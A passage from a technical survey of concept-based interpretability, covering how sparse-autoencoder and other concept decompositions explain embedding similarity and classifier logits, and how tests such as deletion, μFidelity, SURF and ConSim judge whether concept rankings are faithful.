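| Remove from both at once | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Remove from each in turn and add the drops | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
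| Half of the added drops | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Removing concepts only from the husky sentence treats the similarity as an ordinary linear signal, with the snow sentence's embedding in place of a class's weights. Fur then ranks first. This ranking shows which concepts in a document matched a given query, but a reader could easily conclude that both sentences mention fur.

In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) score each concept by removing it from each side separately and adding the two drops in similarity. They developed this method for pairs of images, but the algebra is the same for texts. They prove that the scores add up to exactly twice the inner product if there is no residual, because each same-concept term disappears in both removals, while each cross term counts once for each of its two concepts.

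Halving these scores gives every concept its same-concept term plus half of its cross terms. The halved scores are the Shapley values of the inner product if removing a concept removes it from both texts. They are a sensible default for a ranking because they treat both texts alike and add up to the similarity. But a concept can score highly because it overlaps with a different concept in the other text, so it helps to list the largest cross terms too. In the example, an analyst could report 1.0 for snow with snow and 1.2 for fur with snow.

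The proof doesn't apply to cosine similarity, because removing a concept also changes the length of the embedding. Removing fur from the husky sentence raises the cosine from 0.81 to 1, so fur's score is −0.19 instead of 1.2.

Roberts and colleagues tested the scores by training a linear regression to predict the cosine similarity of 3,000 random image pairs from the scores of 1,500 SAE concepts. The regression explained 94% of the variation in the cosine, compared with 88% when they used only the products of matching coefficients. Because the regression learns its own weight for each concept, this result shows that the scores contain information about the cosine, but not that they add up to it.

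Their method also produced plausible rankings of concepts. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, stripes ranked first, and the neckline was also in the top five. Another top-five concept seemed to represent the contrast between a garment and its background. The researchers note that background concepts often rank highly when the model has no special training in fashion.

### Second-order attribution

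Because a similarity depends on how the features of two inputs combine, Opitz and colleagues argue that explaining it takes second-order methods, which score pairs of features. The method of Möller and colleagues extends integrated gradients in this way. For feature i of one text and feature j of the other, it calculates

A_ij = (x_i − b_i) (JᵀJ′)_ij (y_j − b′_j).

Here x and y are the features of the two texts, b and b′ are their baselines, and J and J′ contain the derivatives of each embedding with respect to its features, averaged along the line from the baseline to the text. If the baselines have an embedding of zero, the entries of A add up to the inner product.

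If the features are concept coefficients and the baselines are zero, the derivatives are the concept vectors. The formula then becomes A_ij = u_i u′_j (v_i·v_j), so the pairwise split above is a special case of second-order attribution. This special case requires no averaging and no changes to the encoder.

Möller and colleagues applied the method to tokens rather than concepts. In one pair of sentences, the encoder matched "not … good" with "bad". Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the 5% of token pairs with the largest attributions added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of the token pairs to bring it below 5 points. A short list of concept pairs could be just as misleading, so an analyst should report how much of the similarity the list covers.

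Computing the derivatives for token attributions takes a backward pass for every dimension of each embedding. Fine-tuning the encoder for the exact version also lowered the best model's rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.876 to 0.859. Opitz and colleagues report that later work provides approximate attributions without fine-tuning.

### Similarities to named concepts

An early way to describe sentence embeddings used concepts that already had names. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (Simhi and Markovitch, 2022) embeds the names of Wikipedia categories with the same encoder as the text, then describes the text by the cosine between its embedding and that of each category. This requires no training, and if all embeddings have length one, it takes a single matrix multiplication.

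The algorithm for choosing the categories starts with 37 broad ones, such as mathematics and health. It finds the category closest on average to the texts of interest, adds some of that category's subcategories, and repeats until it has the desired number, 768 in most of the experiments. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the top concepts were viruses, disease outbreaks and virus taxonomy.

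These scores are inner products with the concept vectors, as in EZPC, not concept coefficients. The snow sentence has a cosine of 1 with snow but also 0.6 with fur. If we multiply the two sentences' scores for each concept and add the products, we get 1.38, but the cosine between the sentences is 0.81. The scores therefore do not split the similarity into contributions from each concept, though the method can describe what a text is about.

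Simhi and Markovitch trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on both the concept scores and the original embeddings. The two versions agreed on 75% to 98% of texts, depending on the dataset. The researchers point out that agreement alone proves little, because attaching random English words to the embedding's entries would give perfect agreement. They therefore asked people to guess a classifier's choice between two classes from a text's top three concepts. The majority guess matched a random forest classifier's choice for 65% to 85% of the texts, so the concept names conveyed some of the embedding's meaning.

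### Sparse autoencoders on sentence embeddings

More recent methods learn the concepts from the embeddings. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and Ye (2024) describe one of the first applications of SAEs to text embeddings. They used the abstracts of more than 420,000 scientific papers and grouped related concepts into families of broader and narrower ones.

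In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a TopK SAE on E5-large embeddings of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The SAE has 12,288 concepts for 1,024 embedding dimensions, and 32 concepts are active for each sentence. It reproduces 92.6% of the variance of the embeddings.

GPT-4o-mini named many of the concepts based on the sentences that activate them most. Some are topics or entities, such as disaster damage or the band the Ramones. Others concern form, such as quotations or the phrase "there is". One concept responds to "Ajax" whether the word refers to a football club, a ship or a Greek hero, so an SAE can represent a shared word as well as a shared meaning.

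Shin and Kim then used the concepts to change search results. For the query "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators", they set the concept "industrial safety" to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changed regulations and permits moved up. This is a case study of one intervention. They chose the concept by its label, without ranking the query's active concepts by influence, so another concept might have changed the results more.

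The comparison is also weakened because the edited query is an SAE reconstruction, so it lacks both the residual and the chosen concept, while the original query has both. In three further examples, the original top five results were less than 0.01 apart in cosine similarity, so losing the residual alone could have reordered them. A fairer comparison would replace the original query with a reconstruction that keeps all its concepts.

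One of these examples also shows that removing a concept may not remove its topic. The query was about a long-jump record at the Olympic trials, and the researchers set the concept "jumping activities" to zero. Most of the new top results were about other sports, but a sentence about a long-jump record holder moved up from fourth to third, and its cosine rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495.

Shin and Kim consider the concept vectors structurally independent because the average absolute cosine between two of them is only 0.04. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025. Small cosines can still produce a large total, because two sentences that each have 32 active concepts give 1,024 concept pairs. Suppose the sentences share eight concepts and all coefficients equal 1. The same-concept terms add up to 8. If the other 1,016 pairs all had a cosine of 0.04, they would contribute about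 41. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of 1 or 2, positive or negative. An analyst cannot determine which case applies from the average absolute cosine alone.

### How much cross terms matter in search

Search experiments give a rough idea of the importance of cross terms. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained an SAE on embeddings from the encoder BGE. They searched with the original embeddings, with the rebuilt ones, and with the inner product of the coefficients alone, which contains only same-concept products. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a relevant document always comes first and 0.5 if the first relevant document always comes second. With 128 active concepts, the results were:

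| Search with | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| Rebuilt embeddings | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Coefficients only | 0.331 | 0.298 |

On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, losing the residual lowered the score by 0.015, and dropping the cross terms lowered it by about another 0.015. On BEIR, which covers a wider range of search tasks, dropping the cross terms lowered the score more than losing the residual did. The coefficients also leave out the SAE's constant vector and any differences in the length of the concept vectors, so the cross terms may not account for all of the drop attributed to them.

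Kang and colleagues trained this SAE to preserve search scores as well as embeddings. When they trained it only to rebuild the embeddings, the coefficients alone scored just 0.276 on MS MARCO. Same-concept terms may therefore summarize similarity less well for an ordinary SAE.

Park and colleagues built a search method entirely on same-concept terms, using an SAE for the retriever SimLM. The score of a document d for a query q is

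s(q, d) = Σ f(q, i) × f′(d, i) × idf(i),

where the sum runs over the concepts active in both. The functions f and f′ limit the effect of very large coefficients, and idf gives less weight to concepts that occur in many documents. *Latent Terms* explores a similar idea, treating SAE concepts as a vocabulary for BM25, as its full title indicates.

On MS MARCO, the method of Park and colleagues reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.368, compared with 0.371 for the rebuilt embeddings and 0.411 for SimLM itself. So with suitable weights, same-concept terms can be almost as good for search as the full reconstruction, though cross terms may still matter for a particular pair of texts. As with EZPC, the terms add up exactly to the new method's score, not to the original model's similarity score.

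### Few rankings by influence

Hardly any published work ranks the concepts of a learned basis by how much each one changes the similarity of two texts. Most studies use concepts to describe or steer a search. For example, Kang and colleagues strengthened an employment concept in a query about the purpose of university education, which raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares the active concepts of a query before and after text is added to it.

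*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) scores concepts by their effect on a cosine similarity, but its concepts are words in a prompt, not vectors. The method removes or replaces different combinations of these words and measures how similar the language model's new response is to a target text.

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Xetrieval*, but they test sets of concepts rather than single ones. They explain a match between a query and a document by the SAE concepts active in both. Because a document's embedding may not express its main point clearly enough for an SAE to detect, they also train small networks to predict the embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose and a list of questions and answers. A concept counts as shared if it is active in the query and in either the document or any of these three predicted embeddings.

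For a question about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary SAE found only vague shared concepts, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found the more informative "Surplus value and capitalist profit". But this concept was active only in the predicted embeddings, not in the document's own, so the explanation needs to be tested on the original embedding.

Cai and colleagues ran such a test on seven datasets. They erased the directions of the shared concepts from the document's embedding and recomputed its cosine with the query. The cosine fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell further than when they erased the same number of concepts from the ordinary SAE. Erasing concepts that were active only in the document raised the cosine overall. These results support the choice of shared concepts, although some of the contrast is expected because removing unrelated content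 from an embedding gives the rest more weight in the cosine.

Erasing a concept's direction removes more than the concept's own coefficient. In the example, setting the snow coefficient of the husky sentence to zero lowers the inner product from 2.2 to 1.2. Erasing the snow direction lowers it to zero, because this also removes the part of the fur direction that points the same way. The drop measured by the test therefore includes the erased concepts' cross terms, so the test shows that the directions matter as a group but not how much each concept contributes.

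Cai and colleagues rank single concepts for a whole search task. For each concept, they count the relevant query-document pairs in which both texts activate it and subtract the number of irrelevant pairs in which both do. Weakening the highest-ranked concepts made search results worse on most datasets. This ranking measures how well a concept separates relevant from irrelevant documents, which a concept can do without greatly affecting the similarity of any particular pair.

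## Testing whether a concept ranking is faithful

Cai and colleagues tested their shared concepts by erasing them and measuring how much a similarity fell. Researchers use the same idea to test concept rankings. A ranking is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but nobody knows the true importance of each concept in a trained network. Researchers therefore change the concept coefficients, or try to predict the model's output from the explanation, and compare the result with the importance scores.

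### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from research on heatmaps. All three start from the coefficients and importance scores of one input.

Concept deletion sets the coefficient of the highest-scoring concept to zero and records the signal. It then does the same with the second-highest, and so on until all the coefficients are zero. The result is the area under the curve of the signal against the share of concepts removed. A smaller area is better, because removing the important concepts first should make the signal fall early. (The earlier table for Language-Anchored Decomposition used a reversed scale, on which higher was better.)

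Concept insertion starts with all the coefficients at zero and restores the concepts one at a time, so a larger area is better. The main text of the 2023 paper gives the order as increasing importance, but the proofs in its appendix use the usual order, restoring the highest-scoring concept first.

In the photograph of the husky in the snow, fur contributes 2 to the St Bernard logit and snow contributes 0.2. The two possible orders give these results:

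| Order | Signal during deletion | Deletion area | Signal during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur first | 2.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 2, 2.2 | 1.55 |
| Snow first | 2.2, 2, 0 | 1.55 | 0, 0.2, 2.2 | 0.65 |

The two areas in each row add up to 2.2, because insertion adds exactly what deletion removes at the same step. For a linear signal, the two tests contain the same information, so a good result on both is no stronger evidence than a good result on one.

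The third test, μFidelity, removes many random sets S of m concepts each. For every set, it compares the total importance of the removed concepts with the drop in the signal:

μFidelity = correlation over S of [Σ_{i∈S} φ_i , g(uV^T) − g(uV^T with u_i = 0 for all i in S)].

A μFidelity of 1 means the scores predict the drops perfectly, up to a constant and a positive factor. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the concepts, but μFidelity also depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose three concepts contribute 2, 1 and 0.2 to a logit. Their Sobol indices are 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. These are in the right order, so deletion and insertion give the best possible result. But the indices are proportional to the squares of the contributions, which exaggerates the gaps between them, so μFidelity is 0.97 instead of 1.

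### Why sorting by contribution is optimal

Fel and colleagues proved that four scoring rules (gradient × coefficient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE) are optimal on all three tests at the penultimate layer when the signal is a logit.

The logit is a sum with one term per concept, so removing j concepts lowers it by the total of their contributions. The largest drop comes from removing the j concepts with the largest contributions. The best set of four therefore contains the best set of three, so removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, is optimal at every step. Any rule that produces this order gets the same result.

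A rule is optimal for μFidelity if each score equals the concept's contribution times a positive number, plus a constant. RISE scores have this form, and the constant doesn't affect the correlation because all the sets have the same size.

The plain gradient and Sobol indices lack this guarantee, because the gradient does not account for how much of a concept is present and Sobol indices do not account for the sign of its effect.

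The proof fails when g is non-linear. Suppose three concepts each have a coefficient of 1 and the signal is

g = max(u₁, u₂) + 0.5u₃ = 1.5.

Removing the third concept alone lowers the signal to 1, while removing the first or second alone changes nothing, so the third is the best single concept to remove. The best pair to remove is the first and second, which lowers the signal to 0.5. Since this pair does not contain the third concept, no removal order is optimal at every step.

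Even at the penultimate layer, the theorems are little help in judging whether the concepts are good, because they hold for any concept basis, including a set of random vectors. In the fur and snow basis, removing fur first gives a deletion area of 0.65. If the concepts are instead the two axes of the latent space, which are single units of the network, the contributions are 2.6 and −0.4, and the deletion area is only 0.35. Comparing the two bases by deletion would therefore favor the axes.

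The scoring rules and the tests also perform nearly the same arithmetic. Occlusion measures how much the signal drops when a coefficient is set to zero, and deletion checks that doing so lowers the signal. EZPC's removal test was similar. These tests are good for finding a scoring rule that puts concepts in the wrong order. But they start from the rebuilt activation and ignore the residual, so a rule can pass them even if the basis misses most of what the network uses.

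Some insertion tests check only whether the restored concepts preserve the predicted class, which is easy to achieve. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added the contributions of single units to the logits, largest first, until the network's original prediction returned. The median image needed one unit for a ResNet-50, and three, four and seven units for three other networks. Preserving the prediction therefore doesn't show that the restored units account for most of the logit.

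### Results at earlier layers

Fel and colleagues also ran the three tests at four depths of a ResNet50 with eight scoring rules. On average, the results of all three tests improved towards the end of the network. This fits the theory, since g is closer to linear when the cut is later.

The trend is a good reason to prefer late layers for ranking concepts, but it doesn't mean late concepts matter more to the network. Part of the improvement at the end of the network follows from the theorems. The quality of the concept basis also changes between layers. If a few vectors reconstruct an early activation poorly, the signal may already be far from the network's real output before deletion begins.

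### Two objections to deletion

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that deletion is an unreliable test of faithfulness. It reports that almost every extraction method came with its own test. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero. None of the papers compared its test with the others.

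Their first objection is that setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept, or may affect other concepts too. In the fur and snow example, removing fur leaves the husky's activation at (0.6, 0.8), which still has an inner product of 0.6 with the fur vector. If a basis contains two near-identical fur vectors, deleting one leaves the other in place.

The second objection is that removing a concept can create an activation unlike any the network normally produces, a problem noted earlier for baselines. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack on attribution methods that exploits this. The attackers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features of real inputs.

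The second objection is weaker at the penultimate layer, where removing a concept lowers the logit by that concept's contribution even if the resulting activation never occurs in practice. It is more serious when deleting pixels or removing concepts at earlier layers, because the altered activation still has to pass through non-linear layers.

To avoid relying on a single replacement value, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (*OPTIMUS-Prime*, 2026) look for a minimal set of concepts whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other concepts take within a fixed range. Their concepts are single units before the final linear layer, but the same calculation works for concept coefficients.

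For the husky photograph, snow adds 0.68 to the husky logit's lead over the St Bernard logit, and each unit of fur lowers the lead by 0.2. If fur can vary between 0 and 3, snow alone guarantees the prediction, because the lead is at least 0.68 − 0.6 = 0.08. If fur can reach 4, the lead may fall to −0.12, and the guarantee needs both concepts. Activations in an ordinary ReLU network have no upper limit, so the researchers suggest estimating one from data, which weakens the guarantee.

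### Predicting the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to leave the activation unchanged and use a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the network's output from the explanation. The surrogate imitates how a person would work out the output from the explanation, so it should be simple and use everything the person sees, including the importance scores. They also want it to reproduce the outputs for all classes, not only the predicted one.

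Two earlier tests, from ICE and ConceptSHAP, do not meet these requirements. Both run the classifier on rebuilt activations, which ConceptSHAP produces with a trained network. Neither test uses the importance scores, so they cannot detect incorrect scores.

The alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each coefficient by its importance score and adds up the products:

estimated logit of class t = Σ_i φ_{t,i} u_{t,i} + c_t,

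where c_t is the constant of the class. One of its two error measures is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true logits. The other turns both sets of logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. This probability error is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 object classes. They started with an explanation that is perfect by construction. Each class has one concept, whose vector is the class's weight vector scaled to length one and whose importance is the original length. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the vectors too. Each cell below gives how often the surrogate and the network chose the same class, followed by the probability error:

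| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random vectors and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's test | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's test still gives 100% agreement when the importances are random. ConceptSHAP's test scores the random explanation far above the perfect one, perhaps because its network has about a million trainable weights and can compensate for meaningless concepts. Only SURF's results get worse at each step. Its 97.5% agreement in the middle column also shows that reporting only whether the top class is the same can be misleading.

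This criticism is fair when someone cites ICE's test as evidence for a ranking. But the test can still show whether the concept basis preserves the information the classifier needs. If the importance of each concept is v_i·w, the effect of one unit of the concept on the logit, then SURF's estimate equals the logit of the rebuilt activation, and the two tests give the same result. SURF's error depends on the quality of both the basis and the importances, so a high error does not show which of them caused it.

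### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds concepts in segments of images, and CDISCO finds them with singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. The SAE has 505 concepts shared by all classes, of which five are active at a time. The importance rules in the second column come from the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*:

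| Method | Importance score | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Not stated | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | v_i·w | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | v_i·w | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | TCAV | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Sobol index | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley value | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Gradient | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

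The researchers conclude that none of the methods is faithful, including the SAE. The SAE again had the lowest error on two other networks, but its error was much higher on VGG11 (0.567) than on InceptionV3 (0.226).

The comparison depends heavily on the second column. MCD and HU-MCD received the score required for SURF to reproduce the logit, while ICE and CRAFT kept scores designed for other purposes. A Sobol index measures a share of the variance in the signal, not the effect of one unit of a concept. Doubling every weight of a class would double the logit (apart from the constant) but leave the Sobol indices unchanged.

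In the husky example, the Sobol indices for St Bernard are 0.99 for fur and 0.01 for snow. With coefficients of 2 and 1, SURF estimates the St Bernard logit as 1.99, but the true value is 2.2. For husky, the indices are 0.77 and 0.23, so the estimate is 1.77, but the true value is 2.48. The surrogate therefore predicts St Bernard, although the network predicts husky and the Sobol indices are correct. TCAV does no better, because both concepts score 1 for both classes and SURF therefore estimates both logits as 3.

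CRAFT's error of 0.878 is almost as high as the 0.883 for a fully random explanation, yet its surrogate's top class matches the network's for 90.6% of images. This suggests that the estimated logits are too close together, as one would expect from Sobol indices. Using v_i·w as the importance score for every method would be a simple way to test this.

The same problem may explain why CRAFT's surrogate did far worse than guessing on a second task, in which a network predicts which attributes a celebrity's face has. The surrogate was right only 19.6% of the time, compared with 96.6% for MCD and 81.9% for the SAE. Neither NMF coefficients nor Sobol indices can be negative, so CRAFT's surrogate would tend to predict that every attribute is present, although most are absent from most faces.

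Most of these methods also fit a separate concept basis to each class, using only images of that class. To estimate all 101 logits for a picture of a lemon, SURF therefore has to represent the lemon with the concepts for every other class as well. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the high errors. The other bases aren't needed to explain the lemon logit alone, but explaining why the network chose lemon over orange requires both logits for the same picture, and the benchmark shows that separate bases are unsuited to this. The SAE has an advantage here because all classes share its concepts.

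Five concepts can also hold more information in some methods than in others, because five of the subspaces in MCD and HU-MCD can hold far more than five single vectors. With more concepts, only these two methods improved steadily, until they levelled off. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO hardly improved, or got worse on at least one measure. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts.

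SURF covers only the final layer, because a weighted sum of concepts cannot reproduce a non-linear computation. The explanation that scores perfectly on SURF is also useless to a person. For example, "This is a lemon because it has a large amount of the lemon direction" reproduces the classifier exactly but gives no reason for its decision. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that a faithful explanation may be hard to interpret, and recommend reporting SURF with a test of interpretability.

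### Testing explanations on language models

Another test is whether an explanation helps its reader predict the model's outputs, a property called simulatability. Human studies are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead of people, mainly GPT-4o-mini.

The text classifiers predicted a person's occupation from a short biography, the sentiment of film reviews or the emotion in a tweet. The researchers extracted concepts from the penultimate layer, using one basis for all classes, and scored them with gradient × coefficient. They described each concept to the language model by the words that activate it most or by a label generated by OpenAI's o1, and used plus and minus signs to show its importance for each class.

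Each experiment had up to three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the important concepts for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the important concepts for each text. Some experiments skip this phase.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without seeing any explanation of them.

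The classifier had misclassified half of the texts, so solving the task correctly was not enough to predict its outputs. The researchers compared the methods over more than 23,000 experiments and ranked each by how many of the others it beat. NMF came first. SAEs tied for second with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. Using the network's individual units came fourth. Giving no explanation came fifth, ahead of PCA and SVD, which came last.

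PCA rebuilds activations with the smallest possible error, so this result shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a useful explanation. Across methods, however, simulatability rose with measures of faithfulness and fell with measures of complexity. Poché and colleagues think simulatability captures a trade-off between the two.

The ranking has some limits. The researchers could use NMF only on classifiers they had modified with a ReLU and trained further. Their SAEs lacked recent improvements, so the ranking probably underestimates SAEs. The ranking also only counts wins, so it does not show how large the differences are.

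The explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have solved the task without using the concepts. The gain with anonymous classes is also ambiguous. If a concept with the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "counsel" has a high importance for one class, it reveals what that class is. This alone would help the language model guess, even if the model learned nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

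Giving the language model the important concepts for individual texts did not help when it already had the important concepts for each class. This is discouraging for concept rankings of single inputs, although such rankings may be more useful for explaining one surprising prediction than for predicting new ones.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a language model's yes-or-no predictions of another model's answers matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. That study's explanations were a language model's own accounts of its answers, not concept rankings, so the figure may not apply to *ConSim*.

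### Studies with people

Many human studies test whether people can understand the concepts, not whether the concepts help people understand the model. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, for example, showed volunteers samples of interpretable and uninterpretable concepts and then asked them to rate other concepts. A concept can get a high rating in such a study even if the classifier hardly uses it.

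In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) set a harder task. They generated pictures of two imaginary block animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks partly predictive of the class. They then trained a classifier on the pictures and measured how much each attribute mattered by changing it alone. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%.

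The 240 participants judged which attributes were relevant to the classifier. Some saw concepts from a version of ICE, and others saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's logit. Those who saw the grid did better. Concept explanations should therefore be compared with simply looking at a model's inputs and outputs, which takes almost no effort.

This was a difficult test for concepts. Some of the network's activations were negative, so the researchers had to use a factorisation without the non-negativity constraint. The five concepts they showed had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the logit. Leg position also depends on distant parts of the picture, and highlighted regions convey this poorly. The result is stronger evidence against this set of concepts than against concept rankings in general.

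Geng and colleagues repeated the CRAFT researchers' prediction tasks with 465 participants and used the same kind of score, where 1 means an explanation helped no more than having none. ACE scored 1.01 on huskies and wolves and 0.96 on otters and beavers. Geng and colleagues' own method, VisionLogic, scored 1.25 and 1.10 on these tasks, significantly better than both ACE and CRAFT. On two similar species of fox, VisionLogic scored 0.98, so it did not help there either.

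VisionLogic selects single units by their contribution to the logits. It then finds an image region that switches the unit off when blurred, and shows people that region. Its success suggests that checking what activates a concept can matter as much as ranking it well. But CRAFT scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves in the original study and below 1.25 in the new one. Such a large difference on the same task makes it hard to say how much any of these methods helps.

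People may also learn more when they can change the concepts themselves. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied concept bottleneck models, which compute their predictions from named concepts. Participants intervened less over time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants had learned how the model behaves. But people have to decide which concepts to change, and may not think of the important ones.

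How accurately people predict a model's behavior is a better measure of success than how well they feel they understand the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised the average confidence of 28 participants from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but average accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.
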